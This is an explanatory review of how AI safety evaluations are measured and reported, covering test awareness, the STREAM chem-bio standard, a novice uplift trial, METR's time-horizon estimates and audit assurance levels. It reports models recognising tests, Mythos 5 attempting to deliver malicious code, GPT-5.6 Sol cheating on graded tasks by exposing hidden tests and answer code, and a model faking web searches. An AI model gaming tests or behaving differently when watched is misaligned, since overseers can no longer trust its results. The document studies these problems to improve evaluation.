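Publishing the method could also help a developer train a model to behave well in the contexts that auditors use, or to stop showing signs that it recognises the test, without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose keeping some contexts secret and replacing them regularly, but accept that this only reduces the problem.

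### Later attempts to measure the gap

OpenAI has tested forecasts of a model's behaviour against its behaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers as their forecast for the newer model, then checked the forecast against real conversations with that model after its release.

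The simulated conversations looked about as much like tests as real conversations did. The table gives three measures of this for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Model says it is in an alignment test | Model reasons about oversight |
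|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Measures of "test awareness" differ so much that a reported result means little without a description of how the evaluator measured it. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified nearly every conventional test, but its reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not think about being tested during the task.

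The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and earlier releases also provided data. For kinds whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But it did not significantly outperform a forecast that each rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

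The forecasts' weight as evidence also depends on when they were made and changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the researchers registered forecasts before the release, revised them after the release but before seeing the real rates, and corrected two errors after seeing those rates. The final comparison with the difficult prompts was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count it as confirmatory.

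Simulation can place a model in ordinary conversations that resemble deployment, and outsiders can do it too. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with a public collection of older chats, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Simulation is much less useful for rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

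For dangerous tasks, evaluators can instead make the tests more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, generated several versions of each simulated event and used a copy of the tested model to suggest how to make them more realistic. They also ran the model inside an imitation of a real coding agent's software. Combining the two methods made the tests more realistic than either did alone.

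A UK AISI study shows why a falling rate of misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a party outside the exercise in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 in none.

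Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the newer models' apparently much safer behaviour to better alignment. In TRACE's terms, the claim that the newer models would misbehave less in real use is undetermined.

Recognition can also make a test look worse than deployment. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than it would real ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of a related set of experiments because they could not be confident of the conclusions. Even for one model on one task, an auditor cannot assume that recognition shifts behaviour in a particular direction, since suspecting an alignment test and believing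 the targets are fake may have opposite effects.

They still recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. In a July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person whom it had described as simulated.

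## STREAM: reporting chemical and biological capability tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including what it could help a malicious person do, whereas tests for scheming or sabotage measure what it tends to do. Some of the most serious claims developers base on capability tests are about whether a model gives meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can safely test this directly, so developers rely largely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks about related science.

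Suppose an AI model correctly answers 70% of the questions in a laboratory troubleshooting benchmark. To get from this score to a claim about weapons, the developer needs a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, for what purpose, and which obstacle the AI would help them overcome. The developer also needs a human baseline, the score of people with known skills on the same questions, because 70% could be better than an expert or worse than a student, and a threshold, the score at which the conclusion would change.

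Even with all three, high and low scores may not be equally informative. Answering written questions is usually easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work, so many models that could not guide a beginner will still answer the questions well. Failing an easy test is therefore good evidence that a model lacks a capability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has it.

### The STREAM standard

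In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A report scores 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for giving the minimum information and 0 for giving less. The information must be in the developer's own report, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere.

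STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score full marks for honestly describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They tried to avoid the vagueness of the DNA-software standard ASB 018, which laboratories could comply with by "considering" a problem. For example, one STREAM criterion is whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the developer described how the test was made.

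### Threat relevance and test construction

The first group of criteria covers how a test relates to a threat. To meet them, the developer names the type of actor, the general kind of weapon and the capability being tested, and explains why the test is a good measure of that capability. Readers can then check, for example, whether a developer has used a test of expert design skills to support a claim about novices.

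Threat labels need definitions, because Meta and Anthropic use almost the same labels for different threats. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) ties its tests to two outcomes in Meta's safety framework. CB1 is the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and its CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should be more specific about whom their tests are meant to represent.

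The developer also states which scores would be strong evidence for or against the capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In STREAM's sample wording, a score below 60%, the baseline for novices with an undergraduate science education, strongly suggests that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has them. An example question and answer, with dangerous details removed, lets readers judge how difficult and relevant the test is.

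The nine criteria on test construction let readers estimate how much error the test introduces. To meet them, the developer reports the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring rules and any departure from the designers' method, and says who wrote and checked the answer key. If people grade the answers, the developer gives their number and qualifications, says whether they knew which answers came from the model, and reports how often they agreed. If another model grades the answers, the developer names it, describes its instructions and says whether anyone compared its grades with experts' grades.

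### Elicitation, performance and baselines

A model can score badly because it lacks the knowledge, because its safeguards made it refuse, or because the evaluator used it poorly. To help readers tell these apart, the developer states which version it tested, which safeguards were active, and what prompts, tools and computing budget the model had. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*), so the filters could not have caused any low scores in those tests.

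An invented results table in the standard shows how much the test set-up can matter. The model scores 47.3% with the ordinary set-up and 63.7% with extra software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. If the 60% threshold in the earlier sample applied to this test, only the first result would rule out the capability.

Under STREAM, the developer reports the model's performance with suitable summary figures such as the mean and maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and the results under other conditions. The maximum matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. If there is a human baseline, the developer also reports the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, how it recruited and motivated them, and how long they had. Tired or unmotivated experts would set a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it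 is.

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison, such as an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable compared with a slightly weaker one while absolute capability reaches a worrying level.

### Interpretation and secret details

The last group covers how the developer got from the results to a conclusion:

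| What the developer reports | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The conclusion about capability and risk, and how much each test contributed | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance | Whether any result would have led to a worse verdict |
| A forecast for the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months for a model with public weights | How soon better prompts or tools could make the verdict obsolete |
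| The time between the results and the model's release | Whether staff had time to consider the results |
| Notable disagreements or uncertainties | Whether a single verdict conceals dissent |

Some of this information could help an attacker. A developer may withhold such details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Readers then have to trust that party's judgement, so the statement is more useful if it describes what the party examined than if it only calls the testing rigorous.

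### Three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to three model reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three authors judged each criterion independently, and all three then settled disagreements by consensus or, occasionally, by majority vote. They invited the companies to comment. The authors had all helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other readers could reach different judgements.

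| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria did not apply to some tests. Reed and colleagues took the best reporting of each item by any developer and found that eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied and another eight were partly satisfied. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, full details of elicitation, and the combination of results that would have changed the report's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a verdict.

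Two cases show how such omissions can mislead readers. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the report came out, but a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

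The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had, so that comparison favours Gemini.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, so the typical report of the time was probably worse. There appears to be no later version of STREAM and no published comparison of 2026 reports with it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and use of outside testers. That ranking assesses the developer's testing, not whether a particular score is reported with enough information to interpret it.

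### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study compares people who have access to AI with people who do not, so it tests more directly than a benchmark whether a model helps. STREAM gives only provisional guidance for such studies, including that researchers should be clear about what their sample is large enough to show. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows why they should.

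In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, the models in the STREAM comparison. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that represent part of the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used the models.

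The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The counts are about 2.6 times as probable if the models had no effect as if they doubled the success rate, and about 7 times as probable as if they tripled it. These ratios use the baseline rate that best fits the counts under each hypothesis. Both count as "weak" support on the ENFSI scale.

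Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that participants with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. For someone who began with even odds, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6, which is again weak support.

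| Sentence in a report | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| "5.2% of novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without" | Yes, this is the observation |
| "Mid-2025 models probably did not make novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind" | Yes, if the statistical model is sound |
| "Language models make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed" | Only with the interval, which includes no effect and a decrease |
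| "Language models give novices no meaningful help" | No, since the trial could easily have missed a doubling |
| "A novice could not make a weapon with these models" | No, since nobody attempted this |
| "Current models help novices no more than the internet does" | No, since the trial tested models from mid-2025 |

Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. This suggests that the models helped people get started, but it is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people who reached an early step went on to the later ones.

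A claim of "no meaningful help" would require an equivalence margin, and it would matter whether that margin was set in percentage points or relative terms. One of STREAM's sample conditions for a higher risk level is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points. The trial rules out an uplift that large on the core tasks, since the upper end of a 95% interval for the difference is about 7 points. But when only 6.6% of people succeed without help, doubling that rate adds 6.6 points. A margin in percentage points can therefore allow a large relative increase in the number of people who succeed.

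The results also contrast with those of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which found that language models could enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. But the novices may also have used the models badly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project.

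### Three kinds of verdict in system cards

A developer has to decide on safeguards before such evidence is complete. System cards contain three kinds of verdict on a capability threshold, and each supports a different claim:

| Verdict | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 ("likely crossed") | The developer believes that the model probably has the capability |
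| Not reached | Claude Opus 5, CB-2 | The developer believes that the model lacks the capability |
| Treated as reached | ChatGPT agent, "High" | The developer thinks the capability possible enough to justify safeguards |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the clearest precautionary verdict. A model met OpenAI's threshold for "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but applied the safeguards for "High" anyway.

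Such a decision can be right even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose that omitting necessary safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A reader who knows only that OpenAI took precautions cannot tell whether it thought the probability was 6% or 60%. OpenAI used almost the same words in its card for GPT-5, so readers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the evidence had become stronger. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the classification of ChatGPT agent as good practice, which is a judgement about the decision rather than the model's capabilities.

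The agent's card is more informative about the limits of its tests. OpenAI calls the results a lower bound, since better prompts or further training could reveal more capability. It also notes that a model with a web browser may look up answers, so its score can overstate its reasoning ability. The card's confidence intervals mainly cover variation between attempts at the same questions, so they can be too narrow when a test has few questions.

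Anthropic's wording is harder to classify. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1 because the model gave specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it treats the model "as having CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic could mean this as a finding or a precaution, and readers need to know which.

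The same card concludes that Opus 5 does not have CB-2 capabilities and poses no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5*, the card that covers Mythos 5, Anthropic called its verdict on that model "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A comparison with an earlier model depends on the verdict on that model being right, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it could be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason.

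*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of a later verdict of this kind, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2 but finds the evidence limited in places. Most of it came from the judgements of human experts, possibly fewer than ten in total, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model on one automated test, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also object that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. By contrast, AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio ran external biological tests on ChatGPT agent.

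A finding of "not reached" also depends on how the threshold was worded at the time. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The company changed it to require that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to satisfy, and a model could meet the old wording without meeting the new one. A system card that reports "CB-2 not reached" therefore needs to quote the definition it used.

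## METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and general formats for evaluation reports

A test result can depend on how the evaluator scores the test, just as a verdict can depend on how a developer words its threshold. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and published three estimates of its ability, ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours. All three came from the same runs and differed only in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

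### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The hours measure task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

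METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. For most tasks, the evaluators pay professionals to attempt the task and take the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. They then run the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then

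probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

When t equals h, the probability is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The six runs of a task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An estimate of a long time horizon therefore depends heavily on how many different long tasks the evaluators have. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

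### Three ways to count cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but did not publish the rate.

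| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

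The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. A confidence interval of this kind shows how much the estimate might change with other tasks or runs scored by the same rule, so it does not cover uncertainty about which rule to use. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each, solves 60 honestly, fails 25 and cheats on 15. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator discards those runs and 75% if cheating counts as success. With 100 tasks, each rate has an interval of roughly 10 points either side. With 10,000 tasks and the same proportions, the intervals shrink to about one point either side, but the three rates do not change.

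The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the claimed property. Counting cheating as failure suits a claim that the model completes long tasks as instructed. It suits a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability less well, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheating as success can overstate capability, since finding an answer key shows little about whether a model can write the program. Evaluators who discard the runs assume that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length.

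Rerunning the affected tasks with the loopholes closed, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, would give better evidence than any of the three rules. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three, so the estimates also depend on how well METR detects it. METR searches for cheating with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs.

### A conclusion based on other evidence

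METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, and the data don't show which rule comes closest to the truth. A reader who saw only the usual figure could easily misjudge how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 71-hour figure would put it well above Opus 4.6.

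METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. In Bayesian terms, the trend set the prior odds, the benchmark scores were the new evidence, and the time horizon contributed little.

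This is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion, and METR states its grounds openly. But its post does not give the benchmark scores, so readers cannot judge how strongly the scores support the conclusion. The argument also holds only if the best existing models cannot automate AI research, and STREAM raises concerns about this kind of comparison with earlier models.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that no GPT-5.6 model reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. This is a stronger claim than the evaluators' conclusion about "Critical", because "High" is the lower of the two thresholds. Citing the outside evaluation as support for the "High" claim would overstate the evaluators' findings.

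METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Because OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, METR thought OpenAI would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model that seeks power might hide it better than this one hid its cheating. METR recognises this problem and says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

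### EvalCards

METR chose to publish all three estimates. A standard reporting format could require evaluators to do this, and researchers have proposed several such formats. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviewed 68 papers and grouped the problems it found into reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Its proposed card lists the languages and types of input tested, and each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. The card also has space for safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes.

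Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models and found many gaps. The developers of OLMo 2 had reported safety as a single average over six datasets, which could hide a poor result on one of them. For Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, the researchers found no specific safety results in the documents they examined. Qwen's developers said they had trained the model on 119 languages but did not clearly say which ones they had tested.

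The cards also show that a form can introduce errors. When Dhar and colleagues could not tell whether a score came from zero-shot prompting (asking a question without worked examples), they entered it under "alternative prompting". Someone reading only the card would think the developer had used another method, when the method was unknown. A separate entry for "not established" would avoid this.

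On an EvalCard, GPT-5.6 Sol's result could be a single row with the task set, the metric and 11.3 hours. The other two estimates would fit in the footnotes, but if they were left out, nothing on the card would show it.

### Evaluation Cards and the survey of published results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, describes software that compiles records from existing databases, so evaluators do not have to fill in another form. The software traces each score to a particular benchmark, part of the benchmark and metric. For example, it identifies a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version. It also notes who reported each score and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and large differences between reports.

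The survey covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper):

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Settings needed to rerun a test | At least one was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Plans and limits for tests of AI agents | Missing in every case |
| Documentation of benchmarks | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information |
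| Independent results | Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark |
| Agreement between organisations | Scores differed by more than 5 points in 94 of 181 comparable groups |

Developers' entries were the least complete. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders'.

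Some of these figures partly reflect gaps in the databases. The documentation score covers 28 fields, so the median of 10.7% corresponds to three fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a detailed benchmark card in the database. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mainly shows that most benchmarks had no card in the database, although their own papers may document them well.

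Reuel and colleagues report disagreement in 51.9% of the 181 groups, but in only 7.2% of all pairs with results from several parties. Presumably most of those pairs had no scores on the same metric to compare. Some disagreements may also arise because organisations used the same name for different models. On MMLU-Pro, for example, one organisation reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes and they may have tested different ones.

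The software could flag the disagreement among GPT-5.6 Sol's three estimates if someone entered them all, but it couldn't have done so if the evaluators had published only the estimate of 11.3 hours.

### Guidance from public institutes

Government guidance relies more on explanation than on fixed fields. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. METR disclosed a conflict of interest at the start of its post, where it said that OpenAI had to approve the text.

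ISED describes its advice as consistent with NIST 800-2, guidance on benchmark evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its principles are meant to apply beyond automated tests. It says almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a second model's score of 87% would not show that the second model is better.

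However, overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two scores differ. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the intervals for scores of 83% and 87% would still overlap slightly, but the difference would be statistically significant (p is about 0.01). Evaluators who compare two models should therefore report an interval for the difference itself.

The interval from 74% to 89% also assumes that the scoring is correct. If a language model graded the answers and wrongly accepted ten of them, the correct score would be 73%, just outside the interval. Under both STREAM and ISED's guidance, evaluators should describe any such judge and say how far humans checked its decisions. This is close to the disclosure GPT-5.6 Sol's results needed, but ISED's guidance does not specifically call for results under other scoring rules.

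ISED, like STREAM, lets evaluators withhold dangerous details. It also advises against publishing complete test sets that developers could later use in training, or methods of defeating safeguards. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked a dataset, and give invented examples. They can also compare scores on the public and secret parts of a test to check whether the model saw the public part in training.

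### How an AI judge scores

An AI judge may score the same answer differently the second time. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured this with 378 actions from nine scripted games about the AI attack on Hugging Face. In these games, an adjudicator sets a difficulty for each action, and the roll of a 20-sided die then determines whether it succeeds. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed the adjudicator, so any change in an outcome came from the adjudicator.

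When a rulebook set the difficulty and the judge could adjust the result, a second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Opus 5 and 6.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the judge set the difficulty freely, the figures rose to 15.9% and 13.5%. Replacing one judge with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

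An evaluator who compares only overall pass rates can miss how much the choice of adjudicator matters. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures.

Epstein therefore proposes an eight-part statement for any evaluation that uses an AI judge, and fills one in for the experiment:

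| What the evaluator states | Epstein's own entry |
|---|---|
| Scoring method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain | Four methods, with abstention only for the panel |
| Judge model, version, settings and surrounding software | Model names, but no exact versions or temperatures |
| Rubric and order of items | Game order, with the text available on request |
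| Agreement between judges | Results of swapping judges and the spread within the panel |
| The judge's share of the score or its variation | A breakdown of the variation |
| Human check of a sample | None |
| Number of graded items behind each main conclusion | 190, 76, 15 and 11 |
| How often the judge changes its own rulings | 2.9% to 6.1% with a rulebook, 13.5% to 15.9% without |

The number of items behind each conclusion is especially useful to report. One of the published findings from the games depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Another depended on 190 rulings, and its result changed in only one game, on one rerun. Reporting this number for GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown how many long tasks determined its time horizon.

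The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein has not yet tested whether judges vary as much when they grade ordinary AI work against a rubric. The study also measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that made the same mistake every time would score perfectly on consistency, so the human check matters even when the judge's grades never vary.

### Complete forms and unsupported conclusions

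Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation, a practice they call "safetywashing". They therefore assign no grades or pass marks, but accept that they cannot fully prevent the misreading. The DNA laboratories' audits had a similar weakness, because a report could comply with the standard even if it omitted which samples the software could not handle.

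Most fields in these formats record facts about a test, and few connect the result to a conclusion:

| Format | Facts about the test | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Languages, benchmark, metric, prompting method and score | An outside assessor's result, but no field for the developer's own conclusion |
| Evaluation Cards | Settings, scoring and source of the score | The benchmark's general limits and intended uses, but not what a particular score supports |
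| ISED's guidance | Method, model settings and conflicts of interest | The uses to which the result applies, and its limits |
| Epstein's statement | Judge, rubric, agreement and human checks | How many graded items support each conclusion |

A developer could fill in every factual field of an Evaluation Card for GPT-5.6 Sol and report 11.3 hours with its interval, without telling readers that another scoring rule gives over 270 hours. METR's post would look incomplete on the same card because METR gave neither the model's temperature nor the number of runs it rescored, but readers learned from the post that they should not rely on any of the three figures.

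The factual fields are still necessary, because outsiders cannot check METR's judgement without knowing which tasks and runs the cheating affected. A format could cover both needs by requiring the result under each plausible scoring rule, the number of runs each rule affects, and whether the conclusion would change. As with an equivalence margin, evaluators would have to choose the rules before seeing the results. STREAM and TRACE already require evaluators to explain how their results support a claim, but someone who understands the test still has to judge whether the explanation is sound.

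## Assurance levels: how access and independence limit an audit's conclusion

To judge whether an audit's explanation is sound, readers also need to know what the auditor could see, who supplied it and who paid for the work. If two auditors run the same test and get the same result, it is weaker evidence when it comes from an auditor who had to trust the company about which model was being tested. Several proposals from 2026 therefore grade the audit as well as its findings.

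### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
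|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, internal records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
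| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and decisions | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

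At AAL-1, the auditor can test several versions of the model with the safety filters on or off, but largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves and checks that the model under test is the one customers use.

The higher levels are meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company misleads readers about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled, while its staff use an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards.

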